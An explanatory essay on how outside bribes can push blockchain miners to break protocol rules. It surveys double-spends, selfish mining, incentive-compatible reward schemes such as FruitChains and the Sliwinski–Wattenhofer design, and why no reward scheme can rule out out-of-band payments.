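# Bribing Miners from Outside the Protocol: What Blockchain Reward Schemes Can and Cannot Prevent

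## What keeps miners following the rules, and what is a bribe from outside?

A blockchain is a ledger of payments that many computers keep and extend together without a bank in charge. Bitcoin, the oldest and best known, is permissionless, meaning that anyone can help run it without giving a name or asking for admission. The people who do so, called miners, use computing power to add new entries, and the system pays them in its own coin. Since nobody vets miners or can dismiss them, that pay is most of what keeps them following the rules. In a bribery attack, an outsider offers miners money to break the rules.

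### Blocks, work and the longest chain

Unlike a banknote, a digital coin is only a piece of signed data, so its owner can sign it over to two different people. This is called a double-spend. A bank prevents it by checking every payment against one central record. *Bitcoin*, a 2008 paper by the pseudonymous Nakamoto, describes how to prevent it without a bank. Everyone publishes their payments, and the network agrees on a single order for them. If two payments spend the same coin, only the earlier one counts.

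Miners gather recent payments into blocks, and each block contains a hash of the one before it. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard function computes from any data, and even a slight change to the data gives a completely different hash. Anyone who alters an old block therefore breaks its link to the next one and has to rebuild every block after it.

Proof of work makes that rebuilding take a lot of computation. A block is valid only if its hash falls below a threshold that the protocol sets. Each block contains a spare number, the nonce, and miners have no better method than to try one nonce after another until the hash is low enough. This takes an enormous number of guesses, but anyone can check the result with a single hash. Bitcoin adjusts the threshold so that the network finds a block about every ten minutes, however many machines are guessing. A miner's hash power is its guessing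 speed, usually given as a share of the network's total, and a miner with 10% of the hash power finds about one block in ten. Nakamoto chose computation as the measure of influence because a vote per internet address would give control to anyone who could collect enough addresses.

Sometimes two miners find a block at nearly the same moment, both attached to the same predecessor, and the chain forks into two branches. Under the longest-chain rule, miners treat the longest chain (strictly, the one with the most accumulated work) as the true ledger and build on it. In a tie, they work on whichever block they received first and keep the other in reserve. The next block usually makes one branch longer, so everyone moves to that branch and the losing block drops out of the ledger.

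The first transaction in every block creates new coins and pays them to the miner who found the block. The miner also keeps the fees that payers attach to their transactions. These payments, along with any penalties, make up the protocol's reward scheme. A miner whose block ends up on the losing branch gets neither the coins nor the fees and has wasted the electricity used to find it, so miners have an incentive to work on the branch they expect other miners to choose.

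### How a double-spend replaces a confirmed block

Suppose the newest block is number 100.

1. A buyer sends 500 coins to a currency exchange in return for dollars. The payment goes into block 101.
2. The exchange waits until two more blocks, 102 and 103, sit on top of the payment. Then it hands over the dollars.
3. Since sending the payment, the buyer has been mining in secret on a rival block 101, also attached to block 100. In this version the same 500 coins go to another account that the buyer owns.
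4. The buyer's secret branch reaches block 104 while everyone else is still at 103, and the buyer publishes it.
5. The other miners follow the longest-chain rule and switch. The old blocks 101 to 103 vanish from the ledger. Nobody can put the payment to the exchange back in, because the coins now belong to a different account.

The buyer has both the dollars and the coins, and every miner except the buyer has followed the rules throughout. Nakamoto points out that such an attacker can take back their own recent payments but cannot create coins out of nothing or spend other people's, because miners reject blocks that contain invalid transactions.

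Nakamoto estimates the likelihood of step 4 by treating the race as a random walk. If the honest miners find the next block with probability *p* and the attacker with a smaller probability *q*, an attacker who is *z* blocks behind ever catches up with probability (*q*/*p*)^*z*. With 10% of the hash power, an attacker's chances fall by a factor of nine for each block they are behind. Nakamoto then accounts for the blocks that the attacker may mine in secret while the seller waits. A 10% attacker succeeds about 5% of the time against a seller who waits for two further blocks, and less than 0.1% of the time against one who waits for five. A 30% attacker still succeeds about 18% of the time against a five-block wait, and the seller needs to wait for 24 blocks to bring the risk below 0.1%. Against a 45% attacker, the seller needs 340 blocks, which take more than two days at ten minutes each.

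Waiting for more blocks stops helping once an attacker has half or more of the hash power, because the attacker is then certain to catch up eventually. An attacker with 60% finds six blocks for every four that the others find, so the gap closes by two blocks in every ten. Starting six blocks behind, such an attacker catches up after about thirty blocks in all, or some five hours. Older blocks take proportionally longer to undo, so recent payments are the ones at risk. The attacker can also keep chosen transactions out of the ledger for as long as the majority lasts. Someone who needs a majority for only five hours has no reason to buy the machines.

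### Honest, rational and faulty miners

Nakamoto claims that the system is secure as long as honest miners together have more computing power than any cooperating group of attackers. This takes their honesty as given. A second claim, about money, is meant to explain why miners would be honest. Someone with more than half of the hash power could use it to steal back payments or to mine new coins, and "ought to find it more profitable to play by the rules". Nakamoto argues that mining would earn them more new coins than everyone else combined, while fraud would undermine the value of the wealth they already had.

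In *Pay To Win*, a doctoral thesis on such attacks, Judmayer (2023) calls the argument that money keeps miners following the rules a conjecture, since Nakamoto never formally modelled the protocol or its incentives. Sliwinski and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Better Incentives for Proof-of-Work*, go further and say that Nakamoto was wrong, because a large or well-connected miner can sometimes earn more by holding back finished blocks (selfish mining). Nakamoto's argument also leaves out bribes paid from outside, for example in dollars, because the greedy attacker it describes weighs only two sources of income, both in bitcoin.

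To say anything exact about such questions, researchers sort participants by what drives them. The usual sorting predates Bitcoin. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, were designing a backup service in which co-workers or students store one another's files, and they needed to allow for selfish users as well as broken machines. Carried over to mining, their classes are these:

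- An honest miner follows the protocol whatever it pays. (Aiyer and colleagues say "altruistic", but a miner who never touches the default software settings qualifies.)
- A rational miner does whatever pays most, counting income from every source.
- An arbitrarily faulty miner, "Byzantine" in the literature, may do anything at all, whether because of a fault, a break-in, or a wish to do harm.

*Pay To Win*, a workshop paper by Judmayer, Stifter and colleagues that shares its main title with the thesis, divides all the hash power among the classes and puts the briber in the Byzantine class. Honest miners refuse every bribe, and rational ones take any bribe that leaves them better off. Aiyer and colleagues had assumed that rational participants do not collude, and counted any who do as Byzantine. That assumption fits bribery badly, because miners who take a bribe are colluding for ordinary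 financial reasons. It was acceptable in a dormitory where a trusted authority decided who could join, but a permissionless blockchain has no such authority.

Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias (2024), in *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives*, describe two traditions of proofs about blockchains. Cryptographic proofs assume that most participants are honest and the rest are Byzantine, while game-theoretic proofs assume that everyone is rational and test whether following the protocol is an equilibrium.

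### What "equilibrium" means here

Buterin (2015), a co-founder of Ethereum, simplifies mining to a choice between two forks, A and B, in his blog post *The P + epsilon Attack*. A miner collects the block reward, which was 25 bitcoins at the time, only on the fork that wins.

| | You mine on A | You mine on B |
|---|---|---|
| Others mine on A | 25 | 0 |
| Others mine on B | 0 | 25 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. Everyone mining on A is a Nash equilibrium, since a miner who moves to B while the others stay put sees their payoff drop from 25 to 0. It is also strict, because changing alone always leaves a miner worse off. But everyone mining on B is a strict Nash equilibrium too, and the payoffs in the table are no better in one than in the other. If A is the legitimate chain, miners stay on it because they expect the others to stay.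 *The Economics of Bitcoin Mining*, by Kroll, Davey and Felten, showed early on that Bitcoin has a Nash equilibrium in which all players follow the rules. This means that following the rules sustains itself once everyone expects it, but it leaves open whether some other pattern would sustain itself just as well.

A dominant strategy has to meet a stricter condition. It must be at least as good as every alternative whatever the other miners do, and sometimes better. Neither choice of fork is dominant here, because the better one depends on the row. If mining on A paid 25 in both rows, it would be dominant, and a miner could ignore what the others do.

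In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy alone, and in a strong equilibrium, no group gains by changing together either. With only the payoffs in the table, everyone mining on A is also a strong equilibrium, because a majority that moved to B together would earn the same 25 as before. If fork B contains a double-spend worth 1,000 coins, to be shared among the miners who make B win, a lone miner who moves still loses 25, so mining on A remains a strict Nash equilibrium. But it is no longer a strong equilibrium, because a majority that moves together gets the usual rewards plus the 1,000 coins.

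Sliwinski and Wattenhofer use "strong" more narrowly, to mean that no *minority* coalition gains by deviating. They leave out majorities because a majority can take over the chain anyway by ignoring everyone else's blocks. Even a weaker notion can be hard to satisfy. *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (2024) gives a simple congestion game that, when some players may be faulty, has an equilibrium against single defectors but none against coalitions.

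### What counts as a bribe

In this literature, a bribe is a payment or promise of payment, from a source outside the protocol, for departing from the protocol. The word has no legal meaning here, and Judmayer uses it for any payment in exchange for a specific action. Judmayer traces the idea to a 2012 post on a Bitcoin forum by a user called cunicula. The first peer-reviewed paper on it was Bonneau (2016), *Why Buy When You Can Rent?*, whose title refers to renting mining power for a short time instead of buying it.

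An in-band bribe is paid in the attacked chain's own coin, through its own transactions. For example, an attacker can offer transactions with very large fees that miners collect only by extending the attacker's fork. An out-of-band bribe is paid some other way, such as in dollars or in ether, Ethereum's coin, for mining particular Bitcoin blocks. According to *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025), research on bribery often assumes an out-of-band bribe, with one blockchain holding the bribe money and another under attack.

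The difference shows up in the formula that Karakostas and colleagues use for what a participant stands to gain:

*U* = E[*S*·*X*] + E[*R*·*X*] + E[*B*]

Here E is the expected value, *S* the number of coins the participant owns, *R* the protocol rewards, *X* the price of the coin in dollars, and *B* the bribe in dollars. If an attack alarms the market, *X* falls, and so do the first two terms. The out-of-band bribe keeps its value because it doesn't depend on *X*. An in-band bribe would appear in the formula as *B*·*X*, with *B* counted in coins, and would lose value as the price fell.

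Bribes also differ in the condition for payment. Take a miner whom an attacker wants on fork B, in the game with the 25-coin reward:

- A **guided bribe** pays for the act itself. The miner gets, say, one extra coin for each block on B, whether or not B wins.
- An **effective bribe** pays only if the attack succeeds. In the model of Karakostas and colleagues, success means that the coin's price drops.
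- A **P + epsilon offer** pays only if the attack *fails*. P is the normal reward and epsilon a small extra, so the attacker promises 25.01 coins to everyone who mined on B if B loses, and nothing if B wins. Buterin credits the idea to Andrew Miller, who devised it against a voting scheme; Buterin applied it to mining.

Attackers can combine a guaranteed payment with a bonus for success. In the attack that Judmayer and colleagues designed, a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain and can release money automatically) pays miners the equivalent of the ordinary block reward whether or not the attack succeeds, and adds a bonus if it does.

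Some blockchains use proof of stake instead of mining, which saves electricity. The protocol picks the participants who add blocks, called validators, in proportion to the coins they hold. Many of these systems require validators to lock up coins as a deposit. Some kinds of cheating leave evidence that anyone can check, such as one validator's signature on two conflicting blocks, and the protocol can then confiscate the deposit, which is called slashing. A milder penalty, dilution, withholds newly issued coins from the offender, whose share of the total shrinks. Karakostas and colleagues report that the Cosmos system combines slashing and dilution. Bitcoin has no deposits to confiscate. A miner who joins a failed attack loses the rewards for those blocks and the electricity used to mine them, but can then return to ordinary mining with the same machines.

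## What does an incentive-compatible reward scheme guarantee?

A reward scheme is incentive-compatible if miners earn the most by following the protocol. Bitcoin's scheme is not, even when nobody offers a bribe, because selfish mining can earn more than following the rules. Researchers have since designed schemes and proved that they remove this advantage. Almost all of the proofs count only the coins that the protocol itself pays out.

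### Selfish mining

In *Majority is not Enough*, Eyal and Sirer (2013) worked out a strategy for a pool, a group of miners who work together and share the rewards. If the pool finds a block and tells nobody, the other miners keep working on the old end of the chain, and the pool's next move depends on who finds the next block.

- If the pool finds it, the pool is two blocks ahead. It keeps mining in secret and releases one block for each block the others find. When its lead shrinks to a single block, it publishes everything. Its branch is the longest, so everyone switches to it, and the blocks that the others found in the meantime earn nothing.
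- If the others find it, the pool publishes its secret block at once, and the network has two branches of equal length. Miners split between them and the next block decides the winner. The pool can lose its block here, and this is the only point at which it runs a risk.

The pool and the other miners both waste work on abandoned blocks, but the others waste proportionally more, so the pool's share of the surviving blocks grows. Because fewer blocks survive, Bitcoin's protocol makes mining easier until the chain regains its usual pace. The pool then finds more blocks than before and earns more coins. For this reason, most of the literature measures a miner's success by its share of all rewards.

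Let α be the pool's share of the hash power, and γ the fraction of the other miners who work on the pool's block during a tie. Selfish mining beats honest mining when

α > (1 − γ) / (3 − 2γ).

The threshold is one third if no other miner picks the pool's block, one quarter if half of them do, and zero if all of them do. When γ, the share of other miners who pick the pool's block, is one half, a pool with a third of the hash power earns about 38% of the rewards. A pool can raise γ by flooding the network with fake participants that don't mine but pass along its blocks faster than rival ones, so Eyal and Sirer put Bitcoin's actual threshold close to zero. They proposed that miners choose between tied branches at random, which would fix γ at one half.

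Above the threshold, each member of a selfish pool earns more as the pool grows, so Eyal and Sirer expected rational miners to keep joining until the pool had a majority. In 2025, the blockchain network Qubic ran a mining campaign against the privacy coin Monero and advertised it as a 51% takeover. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, found that Qubic switched between standard selfish mining and more cautious variants, but over the whole campaign earned no more than it would have from honest mining.

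### FruitChains pays for something a hidden branch cannot erase

Selfish mining works because a hidden branch can cancel other miners' rewards. *FruitChains* (Pass and Shi, 2017) protects those rewards by paying miners only for "fruits", which are solutions to an easier version of the block puzzle. Miners search for fruits and blocks with the same guesses, and blocks record the fruits. If a selfish pool displaces an honest block, a later block can record its fruits again as long as they are still recent.

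Pass and Shi proved that the rewards are approximately fair. Honest miners with a fraction φ of the hash power receive at least (1 − δ)φ of the rewards over any long enough stretch of the chain, where δ is a small number that the designer chooses. A minority coalition with a fraction ρ of the hash power therefore gets at least (1 − δ)ρ*V* by following the rules, where *V* is the total paid out. It gets at most (1 + δ)ρ*V* by breaking them, because the other miners are still guaranteed their share. The ratio of these amounts is at most 1 + 3δ, so with δ = 0.01 the coalition can raise its income by at most 3%. Game theorists call this an ε-Nash equilibrium, meaning that deviating may pay, but never by more than a small amount ε.

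A deviator gains almost nothing under this guarantee, but may not lose anything either. Sliwinski and Wattenhofer object that blocks earn no reward in FruitChains, although blocks decide the order of transactions. A miner can therefore mine rival blocks to attempt a double-spend, and if it fails, it can try again without losing any reward, because it still earns rewards for its fruits. *Colordag* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2023) describes an even simpler deviation, in which a miner records its own fruits and ignores everyone else's. The miner loses nothing by doing this, and there is a tiny chance that an ignored fruit expires before anyone records it, which increases the miner's share. If all miners were small and did this, few of them could record their own fruits in time, and the ledger would become extremely slow.

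### How Sliwinski and Wattenhofer make deviation cost something

A Bitcoin block references one earlier block. In Sliwinski and Wattenhofer's design, a new block references every block its miner has seen that no other block references yet. These links all point back in time, so the blocks form a directed acyclic graph. One of the referenced blocks counts as the parent, and the main chain follows the parent links. Blocks off the main chain also stay in the ledger, in an order everyone can compute, so a hidden branch cannot push them out.

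A miner could still hide a block and release it much later. The protocol therefore counts the steps back along the main chain from the block through which the late block enters the ledger to the late block's most recent main-chain ancestor. If the count exceeds a constant *p*, the late block is stale, so it earns nothing and doesn't affect anyone else's reward. Honest miners publish immediately, and the probability that an attacker can make one of their blocks stale shrinks exponentially as *p* grows.

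A flat reward for every block that is not stale would already match the fairness of FruitChains. But a miner could then leave out references to recent blocks for free. So Sliwinski and Wattenhofer add a penalty for conflicts. Two blocks conflict if neither leads to the other by following references, which means that each miner had not seen the other's block, or acted as if they had not. The conflict set of a block contains every non-stale block that conflicts with it, and the block earns

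reward = *b* − *c* × (size of the conflict set),

where *b* is the basic reward and *c* the penalty per conflict. The protocol pays only after the main chain has grown by more than 2*p* further blocks, when the conflict set can no longer change.

Suppose *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.01. A miner finds a block and hides it while the other miners find three blocks, each referencing the one before. The hidden block conflicts with all three because it references none of them and none of them references it.

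| | Published at once | Hidden, then published in time | Hidden until stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| The miner's block earns | 1 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Each of the other three earns | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| The miner loses | 0 | 0.03 | 1 |
| The others lose, together | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |

The losses in the middle column match because a conflict between a deviator's block and someone else's costs each side *c*. A conflict between two of the deviator's own blocks costs the deviator 2*c* and the others nothing. A deviator therefore always loses at least as much as it costs everyone else combined. In Bitcoin, by contrast, a selfish pool whose secret branch wins wipes out other miners' whole blocks and loses nothing.

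When both sides lose the same amount, the smaller side loses a larger fraction of its rewards. If the miner in the example found four of the last ten blocks, following the rules would have earned it 40% of the rewards. Hiding one block leaves it with fewer coins and a smaller share, 3.97 out of 9.94, or 39.94%. A miner with six of the ten blocks would have raised its share from 60% to 60.06% by hiding one, which is one reason the guarantee covers only minorities.

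The designer can raise *c* only so far to deter cheating, because honest blocks also conflict sometimes, when two miners publish at nearly the same moment. With these numbers, a block with more than a hundred conflicts would have a negative reward. Sliwinski and Wattenhofer need *c* to be small enough, relative to *b* and *p*, that this practically never happens.

### The theorem and its assumptions

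By their Theorem 17, deviating from the protocol reduces both the deviator's rewards and its share of all rewards, except with negligible probability. The proof considers each thing a miner can do. Leaving out references creates conflicts. Delaying a block creates conflicts or makes the block stale. Sending a block to only some of the network delays it by at most one step, because honest miners pass on whatever they receive. It follows (Corollary 18) that everyone following the protocol is a strict, strong Nash equilibrium, where "strong" covers only minority coalitions.

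These results depend on several assumptions:

- **Bounded delay.** Time runs in rounds, and a message sent in one round reaches everyone in the next. On average the whole network finds fewer than one block per round.
- **Constant difficulty.** Sliwinski and Wattenhofer leave changing difficulty to future work. *Securing Parallel-chain Protocols under Variable Mining Power*, a 2021 paper, contains a proof that FruitChains stays fair when difficulty varies, so the gap may be one that further work can close.
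- **An honest majority, with a margin.** Honest miners sometimes find blocks in the same round and duplicate each other's work, so only rounds with exactly one honest block count in their favour. If they find 0.1 blocks per round on average, the attacker must stay below about 47.5% of the hash power.
- **No "exogenous motivations".** The theorem covers the scheme's own rewards. It leaves out the proceeds of a double-spend, and bribes, against which Sliwinski and Wattenhofer concede that no permissionless blockchain is safe.

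Transaction fees are also hard to reconcile with the theorem. Sliwinski and Wattenhofer suggest splitting each fee among all the blocks that include the transaction within a set window, but point out that a payer can get around any such rule by paying one miner directly. Fees can be large. Bahrani, Neuder and Weinberg (2025), in *Selfish mining under general stochastic rewards*, describe a day in August 2024 when the fees in a Bitcoin block jumped from 0.14 to 9.52 bitcoins within two blocks, while the fixed reward was 3.125. A penalty of a few hundredths of a block reward is small compared with that increase.

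Abraham and colleagues dispute the theorem, arguing that the scheme tolerates less than half of the hash power. In their example, two honest miners fork by accident and an attacker adds a third competing block, so the two honest blocks bear a larger total penalty than the attacker's one. But the accidental fork had already caused part of the honest miners' penalty. Under the formula above, the third block adds 2*c* to that penalty and costs the attacker 2*c*. Accidental forks do make honest miners slightly poorer, so an attacker just short of half could gain share this way, but the margin in the honest-majority assumption already allows for that if *c* is small next to *b*. Abraham and colleagues also class the scheme as only an ε-Nash equilibrium, which fits the exception in Theorem 17 better than the unqualified wording of Corollary 18.

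Sliwinski and Wattenhofer use an example with four equal miners to show that their scheme also has equilibria in which a miner breaks the rules. Miner 4 threatens that if it sees blocks from all three others at the start of the second round, it will cause as many conflicts as it can forever, at its own expense. Miner 3 therefore breaks the rules by publishing no block in the first round. Miner 4 never has to carry out the threat, and no miner gains by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium. Sliwinski and Wattenhofer suspect that every equilibrium with a rule-breaker depends on such a self-damaging threat, but they do not prove it.

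### Later schemes and the income they count

Colordag, proposed by Abraham and colleagues, also punishes both sides of a fork. It gives each block a random colour and looks for forks only among blocks of the same colour, which makes accidental forks rare. If two acceptable blocks of one colour are at the same depth, both earn zero. If a miner with 40 of 100 blocks gives up ten of its own to void ten of the others', it is left with 30 of 80, or 37.5%. For any miner with less than half of the hash power, following the protocol is a best response in all but a tiny fraction of possible histories, so the riskless trick against FruitChains no longer works. Abraham and colleagues define a miner's utility as its share of the revenue that the protocol pays out, so this guarantee does not account for outside income.

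Punishing all miners equally can still leave an attack profitable. *Voting-Based Semi-Parallel Proof-of-Work Protocol* (Doger and Ulukus, 2025) studies designs in which each block combines *L* smaller puzzle solutions. One design, Tailstorm, cuts the reward of every solution in a block by the same amount if the solutions fork. An equal cut leaves everyone's share unchanged, so a miner can gain share by withholding solutions to crowd out other people's. Doger and Ulukus show that this is profitable for any miner with more than 1/*L* of the hash power, which is 2% when *L* is 50. Tailstorm's designers had measured an attacker's reward against the growth of the chain, but the weakness appears when the reward is measured as a share of the total. In Doger and Ulukus's own protocol, miners vote on proposed sets of transactions, and as *L* increases, voting for the set with the highest fees becomes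 a Nash equilibrium for all miners with less than half the hash power. Their analysis, too, counts only relative rewards from the protocol.

For proof of stake, *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) proves that a subgame perfect equilibrium exists among validators who vote on which block is the latest. This is a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which nobody relies on a threat they would not want to carry out. It withstands coalitions of just under half of the voters, in an idealised model where the payoffs are the protocol's rewards for correct and timely votes.

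Theorem 17 does not cover miners who leave to mine on another chain. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains*, a 2025 thesis, analyzes an earlier protocol that also arranges blocks in a graph. It finds that honest mining is not an equilibrium in any scenario it examines, partly because a greedy miner can exploit the system and then leave to mine elsewhere.

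*Optimal Reward Allocation via Proportional Splitting* (Aumayr, Avarikioti and colleagues, 2025) presents FairChain, which is designed to provide a guarantee like that of FruitChains without taking days to finalise rewards. FairChain, which a live blockchain has adopted, records near-miss blocks called workshares to estimate each miner's hash power, and splits the reward at each point in the chain in proportion to the work done there. For very large parameters, the paper proves an ε-Nash equilibrium against minority coalitions. The proof does not apply at realistic settings, so the paper computes the attacker's best strategy instead. With a six-block window, an attacker needs more than 38% of the hash power to earn more than its fair share, compared with 35% under the next-best scheme.

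Aumayr and colleagues do include one kind of outside income in these computations, a double-spend worth three block rewards for every block it overturns. Of the schemes they compared, only FruitChains let attackers with up to 30% of the hash power gain from it, which supports Sliwinski and Wattenhofer's complaint about free attempts. But their equilibrium proof holds the total of rewards and fees fixed and assumes that miners care only about the money they receive from it. They list bribes as a separate type of utility and do not model them.

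## Why can no reward scheme rule out payments from outside?

Sliwinski and Wattenhofer's theorem covers only the coins that the protocol pays out. It does not cover bribes from outside, and they think that "no permissionless blockchain can be safe against this type of attack". An attacker can write a smart contract, perhaps on a different blockchain, that pays miners who show that they broke the rules. If enough miners accept, the attacker has more than half of the hash power for a while and controls the ledger.

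Such a contract has to recognise rule-breaking on another chain. Judmayer and colleagues found that any modern smart-contract platform can host one, provided that it can check the target chain's rules while the attack lasts. Their example is Bitcoin and Bitcoin Cash, competing coins with the same proof of work, so a Bitcoin miner could switch their machines to Bitcoin Cash for a few hours, earn ether for attacking it and then go back to Bitcoin. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* presents working contracts aimed at Ethereum's validators. One buys votes for the briber's blocks, and another pays validators to leave, which increases the briber's share of the remaining stake.

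### Outbidding the penalty or buying a majority

The simplest way around Sliwinski and Wattenhofer's theorem is to pay a miner more than the penalty. In the earlier example, a miner lost 0.03 coins by hiding a block while others found three, so an outsider who offers 0.04 makes hiding the block profitable. The theorem still holds because the miner earns less from the protocol, but the bribe more than covers the loss. A larger penalty would only raise the price of the bribe. Rewards in this scheme practically never fall below zero, so a miner can lose at most the whole reward for each block, and an outsider can offer slightly more than that.

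The attacker can also buy a majority, which the theorem assumes nobody has. Suppose an attacker with 10% of the hash power pays two miners with 25% each. The group has 60% and can ignore everyone else's blocks. Its branch grows fastest and becomes the main chain. Because none of its blocks reference the other miners' blocks, those blocks never enter the ledger. The scheme counts conflicts only between blocks in the ledger, so the group is penalized only if the attack fails. If it succeeds, the group collects the full reward for every block, and the other miners earn nothing.

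### The general form

Suppose that breaking the rules costs a miner at most *L* compared with following them, whatever the other miners do. *L* includes lost rewards and fees, wasted electricity and any deposit that the protocol confiscates. An outsider offers a guided bribe *B* (one paid for the act itself), and the miner believes that the money will arrive. Then

payoff from breaking the rules ≥ payoff from following them − *L* + *B*,

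so breaking the rules pays more whenever *B* > *L*. If the bribe depends on success, the miner has to discount it. A miner who gives the attack one chance in ten may want more than ten times *L*.

A designer can increase *L* with bigger rewards, which a rule-breaker forfeits, or bigger deposits. Both are finite amounts of money, so a larger *B* is always possible. Bigger rewards also help less than one might expect. Leshno, Pass and Shi (2024), in *On the Viability of Open-Source Financial Rails*, point out that Bitcoin pays the same reward for a block on a successful attacker's branch as for any other block, so raising the reward also raises the attacker's income.

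Karakostas and colleagues take this as their starting point. An attacker with unlimited funds can break any system of rational participants by offering each of them slightly more than they would earn honestly, so a positive result is possible only if the attacker's budget has a limit. They set it at

*α* · *x* · (*N* · *R* + *S*),

where *α* is the share of power that the attack requires, *x* the fall in the coin's price if it succeeds, *N* the number of rounds, *R* the reward per round and *S* the total stake. With 90 million coins at stake, 10 million more in rewards, a price fall of $0.60 and *α* = 1/3, the limit is $20 million. This is what the participants needed for the attack would lose from the price fall, so anyone with a little more could compensate them in full. If the price fell by only three cents, the limit would be $1 million. The proofs would still hold, but only against attackers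 with less than that.

### Fees that go around the rules

Outside payments can also undermine rules about fees, even when nobody wants to attack the chain. FruitChains, which pays miners for solutions to an easier puzzle, shares each transaction fee among many miners so that no single block is worth fighting over. Suppose a user would pay a fee of 10, which the protocol splits among ten miners. The user can instead add an ordinary payment of 5 to one miner's address, and that miner then includes the transaction. The user saves 5, and the miner gets 5 instead of 1. The protocol cannot distinguish this from any other payment, so no fee-sharing rule can prevent it, including the one that Sliwinski and Wattenhofer suggest.

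They consider this fairly harmless in their own case, because other miners gain nothing by including a transaction whose fee has already gone to someone else and so have no reason to rearrange blocks to capture it. It is a bigger problem for a rule meant to determine how much miners earn from fees. *Revisiting the Primitives of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2024) therefore defines a miner's revenue as income from the chain plus all payments made off the chain. Its motivating example is a way for miners to exploit EIP-1559, Ethereum's fee rule, through such payments.

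### Ford and Böhme: betting against the coin

A briber needs a reason to spend the money. A double-spend is one, but Ford and Böhme (2019), in *Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems*, describe a more general one, which also works for an attacker who bribes nobody. They make three assumptions about the system under attack:

- Anyone can join under a weak, anonymous identity, so the police cannot be expected to find an attacker.
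- The system does not control most of the world's wealth, so someone outside it can raise funds comparable to its total value, at least temporarily.
- The system's security really depends on its participants avoiding some behaviour that loses money. If someone behaved that way anyway, the system would fail, or at least be noticeably more likely to fail.

The attacker joins and behaves well until they have built up the position needed for the attack. Meanwhile, they short-sell the coin on an outside market, borrowing coins and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. Then the attacker breaks the system. If they sold a million borrowed coins at $10 each and the price drops to $4, buying them back leaves a profit of $6 million. Someone who looked only at the protocol's rewards would see a participant losing money. The attack doesn't have to be reliable, because only the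 attacker knows that the system's risk of failure is about to rise and can bet on it.

Ford and Böhme conclude that a designer gains nothing by assuming that participants are rational. If the system would survive participants who behave arbitrarily, the assumption is unnecessary, and if it would not, a rational attacker has a motive to break the system.

Ford and Böhme call their argument a rough and informal sketch, and it doesn't prove that the attacker's bet against the coin earns more than it costs to get into position. The total value of the system is the upper limit on both the funds needed to get into position and the size of the bet, but the bet could still earn less than the position costs. An attacker who has to buy 30 million coins to attack a proof-of-stake system loses money on those coins when the price falls. To come out ahead, they would have to short-sell more than 30 million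 coins, and other traders would have to take the other side of that bet. Ford and Böhme expect markets for such bets to develop as a coin grows, so they think a system is safe only until it is big enough to be worth attacking.

### Zhang and colleagues: a contract that coordinates the miners

Zhang, Bastankhah and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking Blockchain Rationality with Out-of-Band Collusion*, object that the financial instruments in Ford and Böhme's argument do not exist or are not well established. Their own attacker needs only a smart contract on a second chain and something to double-spend. Each miner (or validator) has a share *v* of the power, and no miner reaches the threshold *t*, which is at least one half. Whichever side has more than *t* decides what happens to the chain, and the miners' rewards are:

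| | Majority follows the rules | Majority attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Miner follows the rules | *R*<sub>h</sub> | *R*<sub>d′</sub> |
| Miner attacks | *R*<sub>d</sub> | *R*<sub>m</sub> |

Miners always earn more by siding with the majority, and *R*<sub>m</sub> is greater than *R*<sub>h</sub> because the attacker shares the proceeds. If neither side has more than *t*, the chain stalls and everyone earns zero. Without a contract, everyone following the rules is a strict Nash equilibrium (Theorem 1), because a miner who attacks alone gets *R*<sub>d</sub> instead of *R*<sub>h</sub>, or zero if the miner is large enough to stall the chain by leaving.

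The contract works as follows:

1. The attacker names the transaction to reverse, sets an expiry date and deposits a prize.
2. Miners join by putting down deposits of their own.
3. Until miners with more than *t* of the power have joined, those who joined keep following the rules. Once they pass *t*, the contract gives the signal to attack.
4. If the attack succeeds, each miner who took part gets back the deposit plus a share *v* of the prize.
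5. If too few miners have joined by the expiry date, everyone gets their deposit back.
6. A miner who joins and then disobeys loses the deposit.

The deposit has to be large enough that nobody who joins ever wants to disobey. Theorem 2 shows that this is the case if

deposit > *R*<sub>m</sub> + max(|*R*<sub>d</sub>|, |*R*<sub>d′</sub>|)

for every miner. The best a disobedient miner can hope for is *R*<sub>m</sub>, and the worst payoff from obeying is no lower than the largest penalty in the table, so the right-hand side is at least as large as any possible gain from disobeying.

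Theorem 3 shows that miners who switch as a group from following the rules to joining the contract earn at least as much as before. If the group has no more than *t* of the power, the signal never comes and its members earn *R*<sub>h</sub> as usual. If the group is larger, it attacks and its members earn *R*<sub>m</sub>. Theorem 4 shows that everyone joining is a strict Nash equilibrium, since a miner who drops out gets either *R*<sub>d′</sub> or *R*<sub>h</sub>, both less than *R*<sub>m</sub>.

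Suppose five miners each have 20% of the power and the threshold is one half, so three miners are enough. Suppose also that *R*<sub>h</sub> is 10 coins, *R*<sub>d</sub> is −1 and *R*<sub>d′</sub> is 0. A prize of 10 coins gives each miner 2 extra, so *R*<sub>m</sub> is 12 and the deposit must be more than 13.

| Other miners who join | You follow the rules | You join |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 10 | 10 |
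| 2 | 10 | 12 |
| 3 or 4 | 0 | 12 |

Joining the contract is a dominant strategy because it is never worse than staying out and sometimes better. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect miners to join gradually, at no loss, until they have a majority, after which the remaining miners also have a reason to join.

### What the theorems leave open

The top row of the table is a problem for that prediction. If nobody else joins, you earn 10 either way, so everyone following the rules is still a Nash equilibrium, though no longer a strict one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this when they call honesty a weakly dominated equilibrium. Their theorems show that the first miners to join lose nothing, but not that those miners have a reason to join.

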